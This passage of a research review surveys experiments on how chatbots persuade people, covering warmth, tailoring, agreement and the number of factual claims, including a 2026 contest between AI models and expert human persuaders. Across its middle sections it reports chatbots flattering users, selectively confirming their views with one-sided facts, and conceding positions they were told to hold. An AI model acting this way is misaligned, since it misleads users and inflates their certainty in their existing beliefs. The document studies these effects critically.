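The assistant with neither warmth nor tailoring was the most persuasive. After adjusting for participants' personalities and experience with AI, adding warmth alone lowered persuasion by 7.7 points, and adding tailoring alone lowered it by 7.6. Adding both lowered it by only 3.6 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Participants noticed the warmth, rating the warm assistants 5.4 out of 7 for it and the neutral ones 4.5. This gap was much bigger than the one Sun and Wang achieved with their complimentary chatbots.

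Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which suits a decision about flood risk, and that emojis may make a writer seem less competent. They suggest that the unexpected recovery when both features appear together occurs because personal references fit a friendly assistant but clash with a formal one. They did not test any of these explanations.

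The pattern may also be partly due to chance. Each group had only about 100 people, so each average could be off by nearly 5 points. If the neutral, untailored group scored a few points high by luck, the study overstates both penalties. Averaged over tailored and untailored answers, warmth reduced persuasion by 1.9 points, with a plausible range from a 6.5-point reduction to a 2.8-point increase. That average is the safer figure to use. It gives no sign that warmth increases persuasion, though it is too uncertain to establish that warmth reduces it.

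The answers also differed in ways the researchers hadn't intended. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and both warmth and tailoring made the text easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the warmth penalty shrank by about two-fifths and was no longer significant, and the tailoring penalty disappeared. The adjustment did not remove the crossing pattern, in which each feature hurt alone but not in combination.

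This adjustment is hard to interpret because warmth and tailoring changed the answers' length and readability, so adjusting for those may remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Within each of the four groups, people who got longer or easier answers were not noticeably more or less persuaded, which suggests that neither length nor readability mattered much. The safest conclusion is that the experiment can't separate the loss of persuasion due to warmth from the loss due to simpler writing.

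The experiment also tested only a limited kind of warmth. Participants got a list of questions to ask, though they could add their own, so the assistant often said "Great question" about a question the researchers had written. The assistant had no information on whether the participant had approved the budget, so it couldn't validate their reasoning or soften its disagreement, the forms of accommodation that seem most likely to help with conversion. The neutral assistant already scored above the midpoint for warmth, so the results show the effect of making a fairly friendly assistant friendlier.

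The researchers found no sign that the assistant's manner affected participants' decisions. Of those who had first approved the budget, 57 percent rejected it after the conversation, with between 54 and 60 percent doing so in every group. Some might have changed their minds anyway, but the experiment had no group without an assistant to show how many. A warmer manner, with greetings and emojis, didn't make people trust the assistant more either, as it would have to if friendliness persuades people by winning their trust.

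### An outgoing chatbot and an agreeable one

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, varied the chatbot's whole style of conversation. They had 1,000 people in Britain talk to a GPT-5 model for three to five minutes about one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. They told the model to be either extroverted or introverted, and to argue either for or against the proposal. They assigned personality and position at random, so the model agreed with some participants and disagreed with others.

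Participants found the extroverted model warmer, at 3.42 on a five-point scale compared with 3.03 for the introverted one. They also exchanged slightly more messages with it. But the two models moved opinions by almost the same amount, 0.198 and 0.200 points towards the model's side. Matching the model's personality to the participant's didn't help either. Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did.

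This is a useful addition to the flood-barrier experiment because the topics were real and the warmth wasn't limited to stock phrases. But it doesn't isolate warmth, because the instructions to be extroverted probably also made the model more assertive and talkative, which could have made it more or less persuasive.

The model's agreement with participants' opinions had a larger effect on what they thought of it. They rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, but their opinions moved less towards its side than when it disagreed with them.

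Part of that gap may be an artefact. People who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a more moderate one the second time, even if nobody has argued with them. This drift would look like persuasion if the model had disagreed with them, and like movement away from the model's position if it had agreed. Eder and colleagues had no control group that talked about something else, so they couldn't subtract the drift. People who already agree with the model also have less room to move towards its position, although only 3 percent of participants had reached the end of the scale.

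Even so, the ratings and the opinions went in opposite directions. Participants called the model persuasive when it told them what they already thought. This is a reason to be cautious about the older studies in which receptive wording or a mimicking digital face was rated more persuasive, because those ratings may partly have measured how pleasant it is to hear from someone who seems to be on your side.

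## When a chatbot confirms what the user already thinks

A chatbot that agrees with its user can't win them over to a new view, but it may make them more confident in the one they have. Suppose a man skips his sister's birthday dinner because he is tired, then asks a chatbot whether he did anything wrong. The chatbot says he was right to look after himself. This reply only agrees with him, but he may now see less reason to apologise.

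### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots were much less willing than people to criticise users. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels posted on Reddit, where commenters had blamed the poster. Each participant read one reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the commenters. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends.

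In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past. The researchers steered them towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly to avoid distressing them. Each person had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The endorsing version sided with users about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table gives the average difference between people who got endorsement and people who got disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

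| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people know far more about their own conflicts than about one they have just read about. But endorsement also affected what people wrote to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in half of the messages written after an endorsing reply, compared with 75 percent after a disapproving one.

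People also preferred the chatbot that sided with them. In the first and third experiments, they trusted its ability 6 to 8 percent more and its integrity 6 to 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

These experiments can't show how much of the difference came from agreement. Both chatbots took a side, so the disapproving one may have caused most of the difference by convincing people that they were in the wrong, which would be conversion rather than confirmation. The researchers had no neutral version for comparison, and they found that people often read neutral replies as approval anyway.

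The first experiment also varied the style of the reply. Some participants read a warm, informal, human-sounding reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. The reply's verdict affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but its style made no significant difference to either.

Replies that sided with the user were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The man in the example would hear about his tiredness but nothing about his sister waiting at the restaurant. So an agreeable chatbot may influence people partly by what it leaves out.

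### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of influence in politics. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people and measured how extreme each person's attitude was and how certain the person was of it. Someone can become more certain of a moderate position without becoming more extreme.

In the first experiment that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group used the unmodified model, a second used a version that validated their perspective, and a third used a version that questioned their beliefs. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

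The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbots made them less so. The validating chatbots also made people more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which a sycophantic chatbot usually provides together. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the user's view, while others validated the user or disagreed without giving any facts. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts drove the increase in extremity and certainty, while validation made people enjoy the conversation more.

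That fits the result on quarrels, where a warm tone had no detectable effect beyond that of the verdict. So the pleasant part of sycophancy may not be what changes beliefs. A user could learn to ignore compliments and still end up with more extreme views because every fact in the conversation favoured one side.

People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to be one-sided.

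However, these effects came from chatbots with special instructions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that the unmodified models in these experiments had no effect on political attitudes. An ordinary assistant may therefore influence opinions less than a deliberately sycophantic chatbot can.

### How selected evidence raises confidence

Suppose a user thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a four-day working week makes companies more productive. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The user asks a chatbot about the idea and hears three supporting facts. If the user treats each fact as doubling the odds, they rise to

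1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12

which is a probability of 12/13, or about 92 percent.

A fact should double the odds only if the user is twice as likely to hear it when the claim is true as when it is false. But this chatbot looks for facts that fit the user's view, and a large subject has a few facts supporting each side, whichever is right. If the chatbot would have found three facts either way, they shouldn't change the odds, and the user should still be at 60 percent. If it were certain to find each fact when the claim was true but had an 80 percent chance when the claim was false, each fact would multiply the odds by 1.25, and the user should end at about 75 percent.

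All three facts may be true. The user's mistake is to treat them as a fair sample of the evidence.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, put this argument in general form. They model the user as an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and has no bias towards agreeable evidence. After some initial evidence d₀, the user believes each hypothesis h with probability p(h | d₀). The user picks one hypothesis, h\*, with that probability and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would reply with evidence drawn from the world, but the sycophantic chatbot draws its evidence d according to how likely that evidence would be if h\* were true.

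Averaged over all the guesses a user might make, the chance that the chatbot supplies evidence d is

P(d) = Σ p(d | h\*) × p(h\* | d₀)

where the sum runs over the possible guesses. This is also how likely the user thought d was before asking. Bayes' rule divides by that same number, so the two cancel when averaging over the evidence:

average new belief in h = Σ P(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h | d₀) / P(d)] = p(h | d₀)

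The average belief therefore stays where it was. If 100 people start with the same evidence, 60 might guess one rule and 40 another. Each person then asks the chatbot, which tends to give them evidence for their own guess. Both groups grow more confident, but the 100 people as a whole get no closer to the truth. With an impartial chatbot, they would gradually converge on the right answer.

This depends on the user not knowing how the chatbot selects its evidence. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who suspected sycophancy and tried to estimate how much there was. These users became confident in false beliefs much less often than unsuspecting ones. They could quickly detect a very sycophantic chatbot because its answers followed their own messages so closely. But they still generally did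 worse with a sycophantic chatbot than with one whose errors were unrelated to their views.

### The hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind it. Most people think of something like "numbers that go up by two", but here the rule was only that all three numbers were even. After each guess, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and saw another sequence from a chatbot, for three rounds.

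Every sequence obeyed the real rule in the conditions where the researchers controlled which sequences participants saw. A participant who guessed "up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which rules it out.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
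| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As an unmodified GPT-5.1 preferred | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the unmodified chatbot became slightly more confident, but almost none found the rule. Random sequences helped far more people find it, probably because they often did not fit the pattern participants had in mind.

A fifth version had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically, but none about which sequences to show. Of the people who used it, 11.8 percent found the rule, about twice the share for the unmodified version. With roughly 100 people in each group, that difference may be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that praise itself prevented people from finding the rule.

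The experiment supports the argument about confidence better than the argument about discovery. The difference in confidence between people given fitting sequences and people given contradicting ones was large and clear, but the difference in how often they found the rule was not statistically significant. The experiment also had no group that received no further sequences, so we don't know how many people would have found the rule without them. The unmodified chatbot may have chosen fitting examples because it interpreted a guess as a request to illustrate it, which is a natural reading of the game.

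Confirmation raised confidence by 5 to 10 points, while random evidence lowered it by 57. Much of the harm from a confirming chatbot may therefore come from its failure to raise doubts.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found a similar result outside puzzles. Novices answered a quiz before and after using a chatbot on problem-solving tasks. The less sycophantic of two chatbots changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones.

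### From confidence to choices

If agreement makes people more confident, it might also push their decisions further in the direction they already favoured. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, many with real money at stake. The decisions included dividing savings between a safe account and a stock fund, choosing how much money to share with a stranger, and estimating tax bills.

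Each person faced ten of these decisions. For each one, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one, prompted to resemble products such as ChatGPT, or a more sycophantic one, with an added instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and the added instruction increased this to 77 percent. Even so, the ordinary chatbot pulled people away from their initial leanings.

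Conlon and Schwardmann measured this by comparing people who leaned towards a high answer, such as putting more money in stocks, with people who leaned towards a low one. Without a chatbot, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The table shows how much a conversation with a chatbot widened or narrowed that gap. It also shows the change in the gap between how certain each group was that the better choice lay on the higher side.

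| Change in the gap (standard deviations) | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, both models | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Choices, GPT-4o only | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| Choices, GPT-5.2 only | −0.26 | +0.05 |
| Confidence, both models | −0.07 | +0.12 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in choices by about a fifth. The more sycophantic one left that gap almost unchanged (plausible range −0.10 to +0.04), so people chose about what they would have chosen without any conversation. However, it widened the gap in confidence, as people came away surer that their leaning was right.

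Someone who plans to give a stranger $2 can become more certain that a generous gift is right and still give $2. The extra certainty would matter only if the person later faced a test, such as an argument against the gift.

With the sycophantic instruction, GPT-4o still brought people's choices closer together, while GPT-5.2 had no clear effect in either direction. This difference was statistically significant. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 seemed to moderate people's choices slightly more than GPT-4o did, but that difference could have been due to chance. The newer model may have followed the sycophantic instruction more effectively.

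A chatbot that mostly agrees with people can still moderate their choices, perhaps because they have already thought of the reasons on their own side. Suppose someone leaning towards stocks hears that stocks offer higher returns, that a long-term investor can tolerate risk, and that prices could fall sharply within the year. Two of the three points support stocks, but the third may be the only one the person hadn't already considered.

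Several results fit this explanation. On tasks that had a right answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The more one-sided a chatbot's considerations were, the less it moderated people's choices, so people weren't just rebelling against obvious flattery. Choices didn't moderate more on tasks where people spent longer, so extra thinking time is an unlikely cause.

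The researchers also compared how well each part of sycophancy predicted the effect on choices. The share of supporting considerations predicted it best, and flattery predicted it worst. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the researchers didn't assign flattery separately. But it agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts, not validation, made political attitudes more extreme.

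Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices further apart. But the ordinary chatbot clearly did so on at most one of the 30 tasks, a question about how much people would pay for coffee, and that result was borderline.

Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. Cheng and colleagues found a preference for sycophancy, but they compared it with a chatbot that told people they had behaved badly, whereas the less sycophantic chatbot here already agreed with people most of the time. People may like some agreement without wanting a chatbot to agree with them even more.

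Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models. All of them raised more considerations supporting the user's view than opposing it, and sycophancy showed no clear trend among models released since 2024. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, but the version with the added instruction was more sycophantic than all 54.

The main limitation is that the decisions studied, such as a tax estimate or a savings plan, have little to do with most people's sense of who they are. The researchers accept that agreement could do more harm in politics or personal conflict, where people are more invested in being right.

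### When the chatbot gives way

In all of these experiments, the chatbot either was told to take a side on the user's view or had no position of its own. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to argue against the user. They asked 266 Americans to each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. A standard version of the chatbot had no information about the person, and a personalised version had details such as their age, occupation and written opinion. A control group read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web.

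The conversations lasted at least ten minutes. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants for their opinion again and had the model rate its own agreement in light of the conversation.

| Average change on a five-point scale, in either direction | Person | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The chatbots moved further than the people did, but they usually ended up nearer the middle instead of adopting the user's position. The gap between the two sides narrowed mainly because of the chatbot in 89 of the 166 conversations and mainly because of the person in 36. In most of the others, it didn't narrow at all.

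One participant argued that compulsory community service had led to a love of volunteering. The chatbot was supposed to oppose the requirement but replied that it "can spark a passion for volunteering". Personal stories made the chatbot shift in 40 percent of cases, about as often as logical arguments did. Kelley and Riedl likewise found that a model changed sides more often when its opponent argued from invented personal experience.

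Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted, but their comparison measures only what a conversation added, because people in the control group had also read an argument against their own views. The standard chatbot added 0.12 points on the five-point scale, which would be about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In their much larger British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation added almost the same amount, 2.9 points, compared with a single message.

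The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from about 5 points less change to 12 points more. Because the measure ignores direction, someone who became more opposed to the chatbot's position counts the same as someone it persuaded. The result is therefore weak evidence that chatbots can't change minds in a debate, but much better evidence that GPT-4o had trouble holding a position.

Giving way makes it harder to persuade someone of a particular view. Suppose a user is 60 percent sure that cities should ban driverless cars, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The chatbot gives two facts against a ban, each of which halves the odds, and the user's confidence falls to about 27 percent. The user then raises two objections, and the chatbot calls both excellent points without answering them. If the user treats each concession as doubling the odds, their confidence returns to 60 percent.

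A concession from an opponent may influence the user more than agreement from an ally, because the user didn't expect it. By conceding, the chatbot also uses time it could have spent on a rebuttal, and it ends the conversation with its weakest statement of the case.

A chatbot can make small concessions, such as granting that a bus lane will slow some commutes, and still maintain its overall position. Softening disagreement becomes a problem when the chatbot ends up agreeing with the user in substance.

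Jiang and colleagues did not compare a chatbot that conceded points with one that didn't, so they can't say how much the concessions reduced persuasion. The personalised chatbots conceded more than the standard ones, yet their users changed their opinions slightly more, if anything. That doesn't fit a simple trade-off between conceding and persuading, though the difference in opinion change between the two groups was too small to mean much.

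Chatbots seem to concede often in other settings too. *AI Pandering* reports that chatbots talking with political personas moved towards the persona's initial view 60 to 90 percent of the time. They did so most for extreme personas, which a campaigner would presumably most want to moderate.

### Whether confirmation counts as persuasion

If persuasion means any change of belief that communication causes, then confirming what someone already thinks is persuasion when it makes them more certain. A man who already thought he owed his sister no apology, and then becomes certain of it, has changed his mind in a way that matters. Campaigns spend money on people who already agree with them because firm supporters are more likely to vote or donate than lukewarm ones.

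Confirmation is still worth counting separately, though, because the user chooses the direction. If the man's sister consulted the same chatbot, it might tell her that she was right to be hurt, and both would leave more certain. Such a chatbot influences people without moving them toward any particular view. Someone who wanted to use it to change public opinion could influence only the people who already agreed.

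In the large British experiments, chatbots had their biggest effect on people who had initially disagreed. Agreeing with their starting view can't have produced that effect, so confirmation can't fully explain AI persuasion.

### Agreeable friends

A friend who hears about the missed birthday dinner may also say that the man did nothing wrong. If the friend's agreement has the same effect as the chatbot's, the influence comes from agreement in general and not from anything specific to chatbots.

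The best evidence comes from the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues. They told some participants that a reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all of the replies. On seven-point scales, participants rated the supposed human's replies 0.64 points higher for quality and trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points more. But the label made little difference to how right endorsement made them feel or how much it reduced their willingness to make amends.

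So AI's agreement still influenced people even though they trusted AI less. The results also didn't support the idea that people discount a human's agreement because humans have motives.

A stranger's reply is still a poor substitute for a friend's. Friends know both sides of a family quarrel, and people expect them to be partial. That expectation might matter, because endorsement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Participants often called the endorsing chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the chatbots had only repeated the participants' own view. A chatbot could therefore have an advantage over a friend whose loyalty is obvious, but no experiment has compared the two.

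None of the other experiments here included a human adviser or opponent. Rathje and colleagues, Batista and Griffiths, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbots with other chatbots or with no advice, and Jiang and colleagues compared them with a written statement. The limited evidence suggests that a single piece of agreement has much the same effect whether it comes from a chatbot or a person. But chatbots may confirm more opinions than friends do, because they criticise less often and are available at any hour.

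## Chatbots against expert persuaders in 2026

The best evidence on why chatbots beat human persuaders comes from a study that Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in November. They compared AI models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They then limited the AI to find out what its advantage depended on.

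### The people AI had to beat

The researchers began with 132 online workers, a sample representative of the British public. To find amateurs with a talent for persuasion, they had also run a four-round tournament in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations. They invited back roughly the top tenth, and 87 took part. The third group was 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The fourth was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in the job.

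Everyone argued for set positions on ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy and whether to raise the state pension age. The debaters had chosen these positions by voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively.

The experts had a financial incentive to try hard. Debaters earned £30 an hour and canvassers £140, and the top four in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned £15 per conversation multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so a debater who moved people two-thirds as far as the AI did would get an extra £10 per conversation.

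| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 hours of practice in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |

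The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their instructions were to lead with information, the strategy that had worked best in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

The AI was more persuasive than every human group. Elite debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople but 4.6 points less persuasive than the AI. The researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 318 individual persuaders. The highest, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below the AI's. The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

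Much of this came from participants changing sides. Among those who opposed the position at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead was also larger among participants who began with a lower opinion of the position, though their support had more room to increase.

### Donations and the follow-up

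In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4p more and those who talked to Claude gave 17.2p more. Claude's effect was about 2.7 times as large, but that ratio is very uncertain because the plausible range for the canvassers' effect is 0 to 12.8p. The 10.8p difference between Claude and the canvassers is a better guide to Claude's advantage, with a plausible range of 6.4p to 15.1p.

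The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the laypeople's and debaters' conversations and about five months after the canvassers'. The effects had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. People from the charity experiment received another £1 to divide, and the original conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

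In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that AI won these contests but calls the set-up contrived. Linch also doubts that donations of less than a pound reveal much about ordinary giving. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Linch's best guess is that AI's general persuasive ability lies between that of a median person and a median professional. This doesn't contradict the result for short text conversations, because the estimate covers a much wider range of skills, including building relationships and swaying crowds.

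The format favoured AI in some ways. Human persuaders had to type every message from scratch, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. Canvassers, who usually work by speaking, couldn't use their voice or physical presence. All the human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI might not have the same lead over persuaders whom people know and trust.

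### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers tried to reduce these differences by making changes for both the debaters and the AI.

The researchers first coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and check what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They could also reread those conversations and see how far each one had moved the other person. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance.

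The coaching gives a small hint about whether the AI's warmth made it persuasive. A debater who saw the AI open with a compliment could have copied that in a few words, whereas copying a 294-word message full of statistics would have taken minutes. If the AI's advantage came from warmth, coaching should have been an effective way to pass it on. But the researchers don't report whether the debaters became warmer, so the debaters may not have tried.

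The researchers also limited some of the AI persuaders to about 51 words per message and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters then disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted version.

The slower AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants also rated it differently:

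| Participants' rating of the AI | Change when it was slowed (points) |
|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments | −11.8 |
| How much they learned | −11.8 |
| How well it understood them | −6.8 |
| How much they enjoyed the conversation | −6.4 |
| How human it seemed | +7.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI is more persuasive mainly because it delivers more information. The two ratings that concern information fell most, which fits this conclusion. People leaving sooner doesn't explain the slowed AI's loss of persuasiveness, since its conversations lasted about as many exchanges as the unrestricted AI's (6.4 and 6.5).

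The coached debaters averaged only 4.7 exchanges, fewer than the slowed AI, even though both wrote at about the same speed. People may have found the AI more pleasant to keep talking to, which would fit the agreeableness claim. However, the extra exchanges didn't make the AI more persuasive than the debaters.

### Claims as an explanation

The average number of claims per conversation explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect across the human and AI groups, and about the same share among the human groups alone. But there were only four human groups, and they also differed in skill, pay and practice.

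In 2025, Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, considered it an open question why using facts makes chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive. In the 2026 contest, however, the human groups that made more claims were also more persuasive. People may be unable to produce enough facts in a short chat to get the benefit that AI does.

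The human persuaders also reported which strategies they used. Conversations they built on stories, values or reflective listening were no more persuasive than those they led with information. This agrees with the video experiment in which good listening didn't make canvassers' stories more persuasive. But it is weaker evidence, because the persuaders chose their own strategies and may have turned to listening when someone seemed hard to convince.

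Some of the AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

A rough calculation shows how well the number of claims fits the results. Going from 12 claims to 37 means doubling the number about 1.6 times, since log₂(37 / 12) ≈ 1.6. If the lost claims were the only reason the slowed AI did worse, each doubling was worth

4.2 / 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points

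Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made per conversation by 54 percent, from about 3 to about 4.6. That is 0.6 of a doubling, so it should have added about 1.6 points. The observed gain of 1.0 is well within the range of chance.

The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters fits less well. The AI still made about 12 claims to the debaters' 4.6, or 1.4 doublings more, which should have put it about 3.6 points ahead. The debaters must have had some other strength, such as choosing better points or answering objections more directly, or else each doubling adds less when the numbers are small. Either way, the result fits poorly with the agreeableness claim, because the AI only tied despite making more claims and supposedly having a more likable manner.

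### How much room is left for agreeableness

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how large the AI's lead would have been if it and the human persuaders had made the same number of claims. Their model predicted each participant's final attitude from the logarithm of the number of claims and whether the persuader was an AI or a person. With the slowed AI excluded, the remaining lead was 0.9 points, with a plausible range from 1.1 points behind to 3.0 points ahead.

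For comparison, the AI's average lead over the four human groups in these experiments was

(8.2 + 5.6 + 4.6 + 4.1) / 4 ≈ 5.6 points

The best estimate is therefore that the number of claims accounts for about 4.7 points of the 5.6-point lead, and everything else accounts for the remaining 0.9 points, or 16 percent. Everything else could plausibly account for as much as 3.0 points, a little over half the lead.

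When the researchers included the slowed AI, the remaining lead reversed, with people 1.4 points ahead of AI at the same number of claims. The plausible range was from AI 0.1 points ahead to people 3.0 points ahead. On that estimate, agreeableness could explain almost none of AI's lead.

Each version has a weakness. Without the slowed AI, the model compares AI conversations that average 37 claims with human ones that average far fewer, so the result depends heavily on whether the assumed curve is right across that gap. Including the slowed AI helps fill the gap, but it was also less able to make people feel understood, which may have made it less persuasive.

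Agreeableness may not explain all of the remaining 0.9-point lead either. Sounding certain, writing clearly and organising an argument well could all make AI more persuasive without adding to the number of claims. If they do, agreeableness accounts for only part of the lead, unless something else about AI makes it less persuasive. For example, if people find long messages tiring, that effect could hide an equally large benefit from warmth.

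The main reason for caution is that the number of claims was not randomly assigned. A 294-word message has more room for facts, but also for acknowledging a worry or granting a fair point. If the AI messages with more facts were also more considerate, the statistical model's estimate of the effect of facts would include some of the effect of consideration. Agreeableness could then contribute more than the remaining lead suggests.

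A better test would limit the number of claims in the messages but not their length. Two AIs could write equally long messages with four facts each, one adding plenty of validation and the other adding none. If the validating AI were more persuasive, the difference would have to come from its manner.

### What else slowing the AI changed

The limit on length and speed also made people feel less understood, by 6.8 points. That drop could explain the whole 4.2-point loss of persuasion only if each point of feeling understood changed attitudes by about 0.6 points. This seems implausibly large, given that good listening by human canvassers added almost nothing. If each point changed attitudes by 0.1 points, the drop would explain about 0.7 of the 4.2 points.

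Even that may overstate the role of agreeableness. Someone who raises three objections and gets an answer to only one will feel less understood, however kind the answer is. The rating may therefore partly reflect how much of the person's argument the AI addressed.

The slowed AI also seemed more human, which may have made it somewhat less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more.

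Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI doesn't hold opinions or that its position is fixed in advance. They saw little point in trying to change its mind, and arguing less made them more open to its case. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, a 294-word reply that arrived within a second may have revealed that it came from an AI, and slowing the replies may have encouraged people to argue.

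If so, part of the AI's lead comes from seeming impossible to sway, which is close to the opposite of agreeableness. A chatbot that kept conceding points would show users that arguing with it works. But the evidence on labels is mixed. An AI was no less effective at reducing conspiracy beliefs when Boissin and colleagues described it as a human expert. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people may care more about defending a conspiracy belief than a preference for morning exercise.

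The contest also shows only why AI that argues with facts beats people, because Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to persuade with information. A chatbot without those instructions might use fewer facts and more reassurance. It might also be less persuasive, since using information had worked better than the alternatives before.

The charity experiment gives more support to agreeableness as a cause. Participants rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. These ratings are better evidence for the first link in the claim than the comparisons with strangers on Reddit, because the canvassers were professionals trying to win people over. Claude was told to explain what a donation would achieve, but it wasn't told to be empathetic.

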